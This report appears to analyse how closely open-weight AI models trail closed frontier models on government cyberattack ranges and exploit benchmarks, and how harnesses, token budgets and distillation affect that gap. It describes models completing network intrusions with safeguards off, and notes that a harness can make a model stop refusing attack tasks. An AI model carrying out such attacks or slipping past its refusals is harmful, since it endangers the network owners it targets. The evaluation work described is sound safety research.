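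These percentages make Kimi K3 look closer to the frontier than it was, because a model can collect many flags without completing an exploit. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the most cyber-capable models achieved it on 20 on average. A model that collects a third of the flags but never reaches the top tier does not by itself give an attacker control of a browser, though it could still save a skilled human some work on the earlier stages.

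ExploitBench stopped being useful for comparing the strongest models within months. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, by OpenAI's figures, the model scored 100% on the public test but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The new vulnerabilities may be harder, or GPT-6 Astra may have learned something about the old ones in training. In either case, an open-weight model that scored 100% on the public test might still be behind GPT-6 Astra.

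### Kimi K3.1 Pro against Claude Mythos 5

By the autumn, AISI had built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security. In December, AISI published results for Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5 on three of these ranges. It chose Mythos 5 to represent the most capable closed-weight models of June 2026, although Anthropic had stronger models by December.

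Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that both models worked in the same harness, without internet access, and had up to 200 million tokens per attempt. The first range, Doing Life, is a small company network with the minimum protections that official guidance recommends, including antivirus software on every machine. The model starts inside the network and has 23 steps to complete. In Doing Life Advanced, it starts outside with no passwords and only a vulnerable website to attack, and the machines behind the website have up-to-date software. The third range, Zero Energy, imitates a company doing sensitive research. AISI left no deliberate way in, and a security review found none.

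| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Completed 3 of 10, average step 20 | Completed 2 of 10, average step 19 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Completed 1 of 10 | Completed none, best attempt reached step 21 |
| Zero Energy | Completed 0 of 12 | Completed 0 of 12 |

AISI called the two models comparable, and there were too few attempts to support a stronger claim. A model with a true success rate of 40% will complete two or fewer of ten attempts about one time in six, and a model with a true success rate of 20% will complete three or more about one time in three. So Mythos 5 might be noticeably more reliable than Kimi K3.1 Pro on Doing Life, despite completing one attempt fewer. The two models' average steps were also close, and these are more informative than the completions because every attempt contributes to them.

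The tie on Zero Energy is weak evidence that the models are equally capable, but it does suggest that neither has a high success rate on this task. A model with a one-in-five chance of success on each attempt would fail all 12 only about 7% of the time.

Each successful Kimi K3.1 Pro run cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, an attacker would pay about $140 for each success on Doing Life and $420 on Doing Life Advanced. The model did not refuse any of the tasks, and AISI did not need to modify or trick it. Moonshot had cut back the model's training in cyberattacks, but it still matched the frontier of June.

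### What the newest closed models did

OpenAI's newest models had already solved Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both succeeded in every run that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's July model, never succeeded. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6 Astra finished 11 runs (a technical fault cut short a twelfth) and GPT-6.2 Astra finished 12. The median cost of a successful run fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

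AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy network, and had expected it to remain difficult for some time. AISI reported that both Astra models treated the network as an open research problem, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. It had not seen a model do this in its ranges before.

A mistake in the set-up made the task easier than AISI intended by giving the models too much access to internal systems at the start. They had no passwords, but their position was roughly that of an attacker who already had a foothold. The result therefore shows more about moving through a network than about breaking into one. If Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 started with the same extra access, their failures indicate a larger gap behind the Astra models than failing the intended test would have.

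GPT-6 Astra was out by October, and as of December AISI had not reported any open-weight model that could solve the range. The full length of the lag at this level of capability was therefore not yet known.

### How the lag differs between skills

The July results suggest that open-weight models are closest to the frontier on narrow tasks, further behind in sustained attacks, and furthest behind in building exploits. The first two gaps can be compared directly for two models. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's narrow tasks and nearly seven on The Last Ones, which tests sustained attacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the narrow tasks and more than seven on The Last Ones.

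One plausible reason is that errors accumulate over a long attack. A model that gets through each step 95% of the time completes five steps in a row 77% of the time, but 32 steps only 19% of the time. A slightly better model that gets through each step 98% of the time completes five steps 90% of the time and 32 steps 52% of the time. A small difference in reliability therefore matters much more over a long attack than on a short task. This is only a rough picture, because real steps are not independent or equally hard, and a model can often recover from a failed attempt.

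The evidence that rivals catch up last on exploit-building is less direct, because it concerns the size of the gap more than its length in months. In July, Kimi K3 built no complete exploits, 100 days after the release of Mythos Preview, which had built 18, so its lag on this skill was more than 3.3 months and still growing. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 had at least passed the level of Opus 4.6. But most public closed-weight models from the spring had also built no complete exploits, so Kimi K3's score of zero does not show how far behind it was.

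CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 are mixed evidence on whether exploit-building lags most. As a rough guide, the odds calculation used for pooled scores puts the best model's odds at 4.9 times GLM-5.2's on ExploitBench and 3.7 times on CTF-Archive, which fits that idea. However, the best model was Mythos Preview on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 on CTF-Archive. GPT-5.5's odds on ExploitBench were 2.5 times GLM-5.2's, a smaller gap than on CTF-Archive.

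The order might also have changed since July. When GLM-5.3 was released in August, it was about four to five months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index, which consists mostly of exploit-building tests. That lag is no greater than the lag on narrow tasks a few months earlier. AISI did not test exploit-building in its December comparison, so the government tests do not show whether Kimi K3.1 Pro also caught up on exploit-building.

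### Why a steady lag can still bring a sudden change

AISI concluded in December that the gap had broadly held since July. But the best open-weight models had become much more dangerous in the meantime. If C(t) is the capability of the best closed model at time t, and the lag stays at L months, the capability of the best open-weight model is

O(t) = C(t − L)

When closed models jump in capability, open-weight models therefore make the same jump L months later, and the lag stays the same. In June 2026 the best open-weight model was at the level that closed models had reached between November 2025 and February 2026, before the large advances that AISI saw in the spring. GLM-5.2 got a third of the way through The Last Ones, a weakly defended network. By November 2026, after the same lag, open-weight models had moved past those advances, and anyone could download a model that sometimes completed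 an attack on a network with antivirus software and other basic protections.

Progress on The Last Ones looks more sudden when measured by complete attacks than by steps. The best average rose from 16 steps in February to 22 in April and 28.5 in July, or two to three steps a month. No model completed the attack before Mythos Preview, and the version AISI first tested did so in three of ten attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later checkpoint succeeded in six of ten. Network owners care mostly about complete attacks, which can rise rapidly even when progress in steps is steady.

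The same reasoning applies to the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved Zero Energy, to the Astra models, which always did. OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If open-weight models again take four to seven months to catch up, one would reach Astra's level between March and June 2027. According to Faisal, AISI expects that during 2027 open-weight models will match the best closed models of December 2026. Forecasts like these, which are based on past lags, are less reliable after a sudden jump in capability.

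### How far the tests resemble real attacks

None of the ranges had people watching for intruders and responding to them. Zero Energy had automatic security controls, but models were not penalized for setting off alarms on any of the ranges, and the tests did not measure how well they avoided detection. Two models that both complete an attack in an unwatched network may differ greatly in how easily they would be detected, and the more detectable one would fail more often against a real security team. AISI's figures for the lag are about right for well-defended targets if open-weight models are equally good at avoiding detection, but too short if they are worse.

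AISI also planted a route in The Last Ones and both Doing Life ranges. These ranges test whether a model can find and follow a path that exists, but a real network may not have one. The results on Zero Energy suggest that this difference matters, since Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 sometimes completed the planted routes but never found their own. The ranges were also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services. A smaller network gives the attacker fewer ways in, but also less to search.

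The joint assessment and both sets of December results used US models with safeguards switched off, but CAISI's own July tests left the models' trained refusals in place. Testing without safeguards is the right comparison for a state that has the developer's cooperation and can use the model's full ability, but not for a criminal with an ordinary account, because the filters on a closed-weight model would block much of what he wanted to do. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks. Even if the best open-weight model is months behind the frontier, it may already be the strongest one that criminal can use.

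AISI did not adapt its methods to each open-weight model in the July comparison, and it thinks its results slightly understate what those models can do. A determined attacker would choose the tools and instructions that best suited the model, and might use far more than 100 million tokens on a valuable target.

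## Experiments that change the tools and the budget

AISI's July tests gave every model the same kind of simple harness and the same token limit. That keeps the comparison even, but an attacker can build better tools and pay for longer runs. Testers call the effort to bring out a model's full ability "elicitation". If open-weight models have more ability left to bring out than closed ones, the published lags are too long.

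### What a better set-up has to change

A better harness or a larger budget also helps closed models. As a simple picture, write the ability that model i shows with harness h and a budget of B tokens as

A = θᵢ + ηₕ + γᵢₕ + βᵢ log₂ B

Here θᵢ is the model's ability in a basic set-up, and ηₕ is what the harness adds for every model. γᵢₕ measures how well the harness suits that model, and βᵢ is what the model gains each time its budget doubles. When two models share a harness and a budget, ηₕ cancels out, so only differences in γ and β can change which models perform equally well.

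A change in tools or budget affects the lag only if it helps the open-weight model more or less than the older closed model it matches. Suppose an open-weight model does as well as a five-month-old closed model at every budget, and the newest closed model gains more from extra tokens than either. A larger budget then widens the capability gap between the open-weight model and the newest closed model, but the lag is still five months. The lag shrinks only if the extra tokens or tools help the open-weight model surpass newer closed models.

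### More tokens for the same model

When Lyptus Research raised GPT-5.3-Codex's budget from two million to ten million tokens per task, the model's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, The Decoder reports. That is about 1.8 doublings, which would normally take ten months on Lyptus's recent trend. A model well behind the frontier could therefore match a stronger one that had far fewer tokens.

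The size of the gain is uncertain. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, Lyptus reran only the tasks the model had failed. A second try helps even without extra tokens, since a model with a 50% chance of passing a task will pass it at least once in two tries 75% of the time. The longest task in the summary's listed benchmarks takes an expert 6.8 hours, so the 10.5-hour figure probably comes from extending a fitted curve beyond the data. Lyptus has no obvious commercial interest in the result. In Peters's *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, its founder describes it as a not-for-profit AI safety group that grew out of grant funding.

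AISI and the security company Irregular compared several models at large budgets of up to 50 million tokens per attempt in AISI's tests and 1,000 turns in Irregular's. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the tokens raised the success rate by about the same amount. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained too, but newer ones gained more. Earlier models tended to lose track of their work or fail to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly prolonged their failed attempts.

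AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses similar gains in hours of expert work:

| Model | Success rate | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex (Lyptus) | 50% | 3.1 hours at 2 million tokens | 10.5 hours at 10 million |
| One recent frontier model (AISI) | 80% | 40 minutes at 2.5 million | 4 hours at 50 million |
| Current frontier, from a fitted trend (AISI) | 80% | 2 hours at 2.5 million | 14 hours at 50 million |

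With 50 million tokens, the weaker model in AISI's data could handle tasks twice as long as the current frontier could with 2.5 million. At equal budgets, it trailed by a factor of 3 with 2.5 million tokens and 3.5 with 50 million. These figures are rounded, but they show no sign that giving both models more tokens helps the weaker one catch up. AISI also found that the frontier trend across the past year's models was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

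*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the paper behind much of this work, tested only closed-weight models, so it does not show how well open-weight models use extra tokens. An open-weight model from June might use them as well as a closed model from June, or only as well as the older closed model it matches. The best direct evidence is AISI's July rerun of the narrow tasks with twenty times the tokens. This did not visibly shorten the lag, but AISI also enlarged the set of tasks, so the rerun does not isolate the effect of the larger budget.

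### Whether token limits penalise long reasoning

AISI cautions that its July results slightly understate the open-weight models because it did not tune the harness to them. Models differ in which instructions they follow best, how they call tools and how well they handle a long history, so a shared harness can suit one better than another. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that a simple harness and a limit of 2.5 million tokens make results comparable over time. Without the limit, the best models solve so many of the narrow tasks that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon for those models.

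Another objection, raised after the July assessment of Kimi K3, is that a token limit penalises models that reason at length. AISI's published method counts both the text a model reads and the text it writes against the budget. The model rereads its history at every turn, so if that history averages 100,000 tokens, a budget of 100 million allows about 1,000 turns. A model that reasons at length fills its history sooner, so it gets fewer turns or the harness has to replace more of the history with summaries, which can lose details.

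This does not explain why GLM-5.2 stalled on The Last Ones, since it used no more tokens than other models to make its early progress. The objection is more plausible for Kimi K3, which has a reputation for using many tokens. A rerun with a higher limit would show how much the token limit held Kimi K3 back, but the closed models would need the same increase, because AISI expects them to get further on the range too with more than 100 million tokens.

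Attackers pay in money rather than tokens, so it is also reasonable to compare models at equal cost. At the prices AISI used in July, the cost of one Opus 4.5 run would cover about six more doublings of V4-Pro's token budget. The cost of a run with either Opus model would cover less than one more doubling of GLM-5.2's. Matching costs could therefore shorten V4-Pro's lag considerably if it can use the extra tokens, but would probably do little for GLM-5.2. AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success eventually rises with the budget, because attempts continue long after they have gone wrong.

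### Better tools

Booz Allen, an American consulting firm with a stake in the subject, tested 18 models against a live corporate network for *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). Each model issued commands one at a time, without a supporting harness, and the firm repeated every test. The report's Cyber Weapon Index averages two scores, one for finding vulnerabilities in compiled programs and one for progress through an intrusion. Claude Mythos scored 80, Kimi K3 38, GLM-5.2 37 and Claude Sonnet 5 13.

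Booz Allen then gave Claude Sonnet an attack harness and reported that it "rivaled" Mythos. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* identifies the model as Sonnet 5 and describes this as closing a gap of 67 points. But that gap was measured between the two models without harnesses, and "rivaled" is not a score for Sonnet with one. The comparison also gives a harness only to Sonnet. A harness might have improved Mythos too, although Mythos had limited room to improve on this test because it already took control of the network every time it started with a stolen password.

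Fewer refusals could explain some of Sonnet's gain. Booz Allen found that a model may refuse an attack in one set-up and carry it out in another. A harness that only stopped Sonnet from refusing would make it look far more capable, but would do much less for an open-weight model that seldom refuses.

Booz Allen did not test Chinese or open-weight models with optimised harnesses, so the experiment gives no new estimate of the lag. The firm still thinks that fully capable combinations of the two probably exist. The Next Web notes that the firm has a commercial interest, since it released the index alongside a product for disrupting autonomous attacks.

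By 28 October, Booz Allen (2026) had expanded the index to 30 models, still tested without harnesses. A new model, GLM-5.3-Flash, had raised the best Chinese score for carrying out attacks from 47 to 70 without any change in the tools. The best American score was 86.

Experiments in software engineering show more clearly how harnesses affect comparisons. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a test in which changing the harness cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68% to 34% and GPT-5's from 46% to 12%. Both fell 34 points, so Sonnet stayed 22 points ahead. OpenAI's smaller o4-mini lost nearly 48 points in the same test. Changing the harness can move scores a lot without changing the order of two models, though it may affect a third model more.

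Weaker models seem to gain more from a harness in many cases. *Beyond the Model* (2026) found this on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software repairs, although models that are too weak may be unable to use a complex harness. Part of the pattern may come from measuring gains in percentage points. If a harness doubles every model's odds of success, a model at 40% rises to 57%, while one at 90% rises only to 95%. The weaker model gains 17 points and the stronger one 5, but the ratio of their odds stays the same.

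*Cochise* (2026) argues that in penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission), smaller models still benefit from explicit structure that frontier models increasingly do without. The best open-weight models may also be starting to need it less. PentesterLab (2026) reports that Winfunc, which used GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 to look for flaws, is removing parts of its harness because current models need less guidance. If that holds generally, a better harness would improve the open-weight models of late 2026 less than it improved earlier ones.

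### Open models in purpose-built harnesses

Harnesses may narrow the gap most in finding vulnerabilities, the skill that the published lags cover least. Niels Provos, who wrote the open-source harness IronCurtain, describes his results in APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026). Using Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM-5.1, he reproduced flaws credited to the newest frontier models and found new flaws. His results show that older models can make such discoveries, but not how often they succeed or how many more flaws a stronger model would find in the same harness. Provos also has an interest in showing that his software matters.

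*We have Mythos at Home* (2026), from the security company Semgrep, tested how well GLM-5.2 and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, find access-control flaws that let one user reach another's data. GLM-5.2 scored 39% and Claude Code 32% on a measure that rewards finding real flaws and penalises false alarms. Semgrep's own pipeline, which uses a purpose-built harness, scored 53–61%. The harness appears to have made more difference than the choice between these two models, but Semgrep sells that pipeline. In *Beyond Fable*, the security consultancy SRLabs likewise reports that a small Qwen model running on a laptop produced about as many findings as Opus 4.6 on two apps, though the findings may not have been equally accurate or serious.

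### Two cheap models against an expensive one

The security researcher Noah Lebovic tested models on ten scenarios based on vulnerabilities his team had already found, including an account takeover at a large American bank. The details were not public, so developers could not have trained on them. Each model had budgets of 5 million and 25 million tokens and earned full marks if it found and exploited the flaw by itself.

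Lebovic (2026) reports in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that GLM-5.1 beat Opus 4.6 on ten scenarios but lost to Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.1 came out only about two months after Opus 4.6, so its lag on these scenarios was two months or less, unless another closed model had already reached its level. That is well below AISI's estimates for GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro. But with ten scenarios, one or two results can change the order, and the team's choice of vulnerabilities might suit some models better than others.

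In *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, Lebovic (2026) then combined GLM-5.1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was weaker on its own but solved different scenarios. When he took the better of the two results each time, the pair matched Opus 4.7. A full pass through the scenarios cost $3.57 with V4-Pro and $129.24 with Opus 4.7. He argues that doubling the token budget is fair because most users run out of money before tokens.

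The better of two results usually beats a single result, even when both come from the same model. A second run of Opus 4.7 would show whether the pair had caught up with it at equal effort, and a second run of GLM-5.1 would show whether combining different models helps more than repeating one. An attacker with a fixed budget may not care about the distinction, because he can keep whichever attempt works, and for him the pair was a cheap substitute for Opus 4.7 on these scenarios.

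### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive test would run open-weight models and a series of closed models with known release dates on the same unpublished tasks, including long attacks, with safeguards off. Each model would be tested in a plain harness, in the harness its developer recommends, and in a harness tuned for it, with equal tuning effort for every model. Testers would run each combination at several token limits and record the cost. Researchers could then calculate the lag separately for each harness and budget. For example, if GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 before tuning but matched Mythos Preview after all three models had been tuned with equal effort, the published lag would be about two months too long.

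The short tasks need not cost much. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) found that 25 software engineering tasks, chosen to suit the model being tested, gave estimates of ability that correlated at 0.98 with those from the full set of 500. Testers need to know the tasks' difficulties beforehand to use this method, and it cannot replace repeated runs through a long attack. To distinguish a 40% success rate from a 60% one with reasonable confidence, testers need about 95 runs of each model, whereas AISI usually makes ten. At $85 a run, 95 runs would cost about $8,000 for each model in each set-up.

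## Distillation: how it works and what is known of the campaigns

Better tools and larger budgets change what a finished model can do. Distillation can save a rival time earlier, while it is still training the model. American officials describe distillation as the core of how Chinese companies keep up, while some researchers who train models think it gives a useful start and not much more. The more distillation helps rivals, the more a company or state can prolong a cyber lead by restricting who can query its best model.

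### From prompts to a trained student

In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described distillation as prompting one model for outputs that can be used to train another. The first model is called the teacher and the second the student. Companies often do this with their own models to make small, cheap versions of large ones.

The developer first collects prompts, which determine what the student will learn. A company that wants a better coding model, for example, sends the teacher programming tasks. Lambert's *How distillation is used today* puts a typical set at around a million prompts and says that getting good ones is often the hardest part. The teacher answers each prompt, ideally showing its reasoning. The developer then throws out bad answers, such as code that fails its tests, and may keep only the best of several attempts at the same task.

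Finally, the developer trains the student to predict the teacher's text one token at a time. If x is a prompt, y is the teacher's answer and yₜ is the t-th token of that answer, the training loss is

L(θ) = −Σ w(x, y) Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p_θ is the probability that the student, with weights θ, gives to the token the teacher wrote. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the student gives it a 50% chance, and 0.11 if the student gives it 90%. Training adjusts θ to reduce the total loss, so the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

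The factor w(x, y) sets how much each example counts. In the simplest version every example counts equally, but *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gave more weight to the examples that helped the student most on a separate set of problems. The paper tested this on outputs that the teacher's owner had altered to make them less useful for copying. Reweighting raised the student's accuracy by roughly half on two sets of maths problems, compared with equal weighting. Defences of this kind are therefore weaker than tests with equal weighting suggest.

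Besides supplying text to imitate, a teacher can clean training data and grade the student's own attempts, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS. Grading is useful in reinforcement learning, where the student practises on tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed.

### Copying text instead of probabilities

Before a language model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The original form of distillation trains the student to match all of them. Hinton and colleagues introduced it in 2015 for image classification, according to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026). For text, the loss is

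L = −Σₜ Σᵥ q(v) log p(v)

where q(v) is the teacher's probability for token v at position t, and p(v) is the student's.

Suppose a teacher model is fixing a program and gives a 60% chance to reading a file next, 30% to running the tests and 10% to editing the code. A student model with access to the probabilities gets all three numbers at once, while one with only the text sees a single action, such as reading a file. Averaged over many samples of the teacher's text, the loss from training on the text equals the loss from training on the probabilities, so the student can learn the same thing from text but needs more of it because the samples are noisier.

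Companies that sell access to closed-weight models do not reveal the models' full output probabilities. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, says this makes the original method, which trains on those probabilities, impossible through their services. Distillation now nearly always means training on text that another model generated.

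This matters for interpreting the best-known recent experiment, in which DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into smaller models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) states in a note that the smaller models had access to R1's full probabilities, but *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) describes the method as training on R1's outputs. The second account seems to be right, and if so, the experiment is a fair guide to what a rival could do with text alone.

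### Why visible reasoning is worth more than answers

The answer to a maths problem may be a single number, which gives the student almost nothing to learn from. The reasoning behind it can run to thousands of tokens and shows how to solve the problem. In a hacking task, the final answer might be a password, while the reasoning shows which leads the model tried, why it dropped them and what it did after a failed attempt.

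The quality of the reasoning in the transcripts also matters. In an example from Allouah and colleagues, a useful transcript works out that a man who drove 37,000 miles every four months covered 111,000 miles a year and 999,000 in nine years. Another transcript begins sensibly but then repeats the same word over and over, so it counts for very little when the student model's training weights examples by their usefulness.

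Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, calls step-by-step reasoning the most expensive capability to build and the one in which American companies lead most clearly. Those companies now tend to hide their models' full reasoning and show users a short summary. This reduces what a student model can learn, but student models in Allouah and colleagues' experiments still gained some ability from the summaries that commercial models provide.

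### What passes to the student

In 2023, researchers at Berkeley found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up its style much better than its ability. Those students were small and learned mostly from short answers, before reasoning models existed. DeepSeek's experiment in early 2025 gave a much better result. It trained four versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on R1's outputs, with these scores on two sets of maths problems (AIME and MATH) and one of graduate-level science questions (GPQA), as Epoch AI reports:

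| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Active parameters are those a model uses to process each token. R1 has far more parameters in total, so even the largest student is much smaller than its teacher.

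Measured by odds of success, the smallest student's loss relative to R1 on MATH was in the same range as its losses on AIME and GPQA. R1's odds were 6.9 times the student's on MATH, 9.7 times on AIME and 4.9 times on GPQA. In raw scores, the student seems to keep nearly all of R1's ability on MATH and lose most of it on AIME, partly because MATH is too easy for R1 and the high scores hide the loss.

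*TeacherGRPO* (2026), one of several papers on reducing this loss, reports that small students improve more when the teacher has first learned to reason in a way that suits them. But limited capacity is mainly a problem for small models, and Kimi K3 is not a small student, so its developer would be more likely to run into other limits.

A teacher model that works well for one skill may work poorly for another. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) trained student models with fewer than a billion parameters to summarise and classify articles. A reasoning teacher improved their summaries, while a larger teacher with added synthetic data improved their classification. The highest-scoring teacher is not always the best choice. According to Lambert, developers of fully open models have struggled to improve their training by switching to the strongest available teachers, and have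 often done better with a smaller one. Sometimes a new teacher makes the student worse for no obvious reason.

Long tasks are also difficult to distill because a transcript only shows what the teacher did in the situations it reached. A weaker student makes different mistakes and reaches situations that few or no transcripts cover, and a 32-step attack gives it many chances to do so. Training the student on its own attempts can fill that gap, which is why Epoch AI doubts that distillation alone can produce a model that reasons well across many kinds of task.

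There is much less experimental evidence on agent skills than on maths. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) comes closest. It turned a teacher's reasoning into written advice and put the advice in the students' prompts, without training the students. Performance rose in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 3.5 percentage points on average, and ten of the gains were statistically significant. That is a modest benefit on short programming problems. None of these experiments tested hacking.

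### What Anthropic reported in February

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts that it called fraudulent. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers from training competing models on its outputs.

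Exchanges are an awkward unit, because one could contain a sentence or a long session of programming. As an illustration, Interconnects assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens for each. Applied to each company's count, that gives:

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Tokens, as an illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, answers on politically sensitive topics | 1.5–3.8 billion |
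| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agent work, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools | 130–325 billion |

The total is about 165–415 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to distil R1 into the Qwen models, and Interconnects puts the corresponding training set for Olmo 3, an open American model, at 20 billion. MiniMax and Moonshot therefore had enough data to make a difference to their models. DeepSeek's share was smaller than the set it had used for the Qwen models, and Interconnects expected it to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek V4.

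These token counts could easily be too high. An agent sends its growing history back to the model at every turn, so if each turn counted as an exchange, most of the tokens would be repeats. At 1,000 new tokens per exchange, the total would be about 16 billion. The developer would then discard part of that during selection.

CNAS overstates how much the distilled data would exceed R1's own fine-tuning set, which it puts at 6.4 billion tokens. It argues that even a third of the 150–400 billion total would be larger by orders of magnitude, but a third is about 8 to 21 times as much, or roughly one order of magnitude. DeepSeek's actual share of the exchanges was under 1%.

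Anthropic also reported that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A student's developer can thus start collecting data from a new teacher almost at once, though the training that follows still takes time. Anthropic did not list hacking among the targets, but skill at coding and using tools is much of what a hacking agent needs.

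### The later accusations

The White House made its first formal accusation in April, when Michael Kratsios, its director of science and technology policy, wrote to federal agencies about "industrial-scale campaigns" based mainly in China, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports. On 22 July, six days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, he said the government had information that the company had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026).

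On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) made a much broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development rather than a supplement to it.

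Two of the claims concern models that matter for the cyber lag. The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026.

The agencies were less careful in listing the teacher models. They say that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But R1 came out in January 2025, before GPT-5 came out in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but that still would not fit the dates they gave. Among Moonshot's teachers they list GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download.

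In October, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, added up the counts in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, reaching a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude through about 49,000 accounts. The increase since February comes from a second disclosure by Anthropic, which attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026, an average of 640,000 a day, to operators affiliated with Alibaba. SCSP notes that all these figures are allegations by Anthropic, which sells Claude, that nobody has independently verified them, and that they cover different periods.

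### The replies

China's Ministry of Commerce called the September accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry called distillation a common, neutral technique, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the advisory.

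The commerce ministry had taken a similar position after the accusation about Kimi K3. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated the statement, points out that the ministry both denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that everybody distils. The second claim makes the first harder to believe, though the two don't strictly contradict each other.

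The ministry is right that distillation goes in both directions. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its model Inkling. American officials object to companies using distillation on services that had refused them access, not to the technique itself. That distinction matters in law and diplomacy, but permission doesn't affect how well a student model learns from the outputs.

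### Whether distillation explains the short lag

The argument that distillation has a large effect starts with computing power. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Yet those companies have stayed within months of the frontier. Epoch AI considered three explanations (better ideas, copying published ideas and distillation) and found distillation the most convincing. It guessed that distillation lets a company come close to frontier ability with several times less computing, though probably not ten times less.

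The scale of the campaigns shows only that distillation is worth at least a little. CNAS argues that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market would hardly run such large campaigns for nothing, but the campaigns cost little for their size. Fortune puts the price of Fable's output at $50 per million tokens, which is expensive for a model. Even at that price, the 34–85 billion tokens in the Moonshot illustration would cost $1.7–4.3 million, and Moonshot raised $2 billion in May. A company would reasonably pay that to save a week or two.

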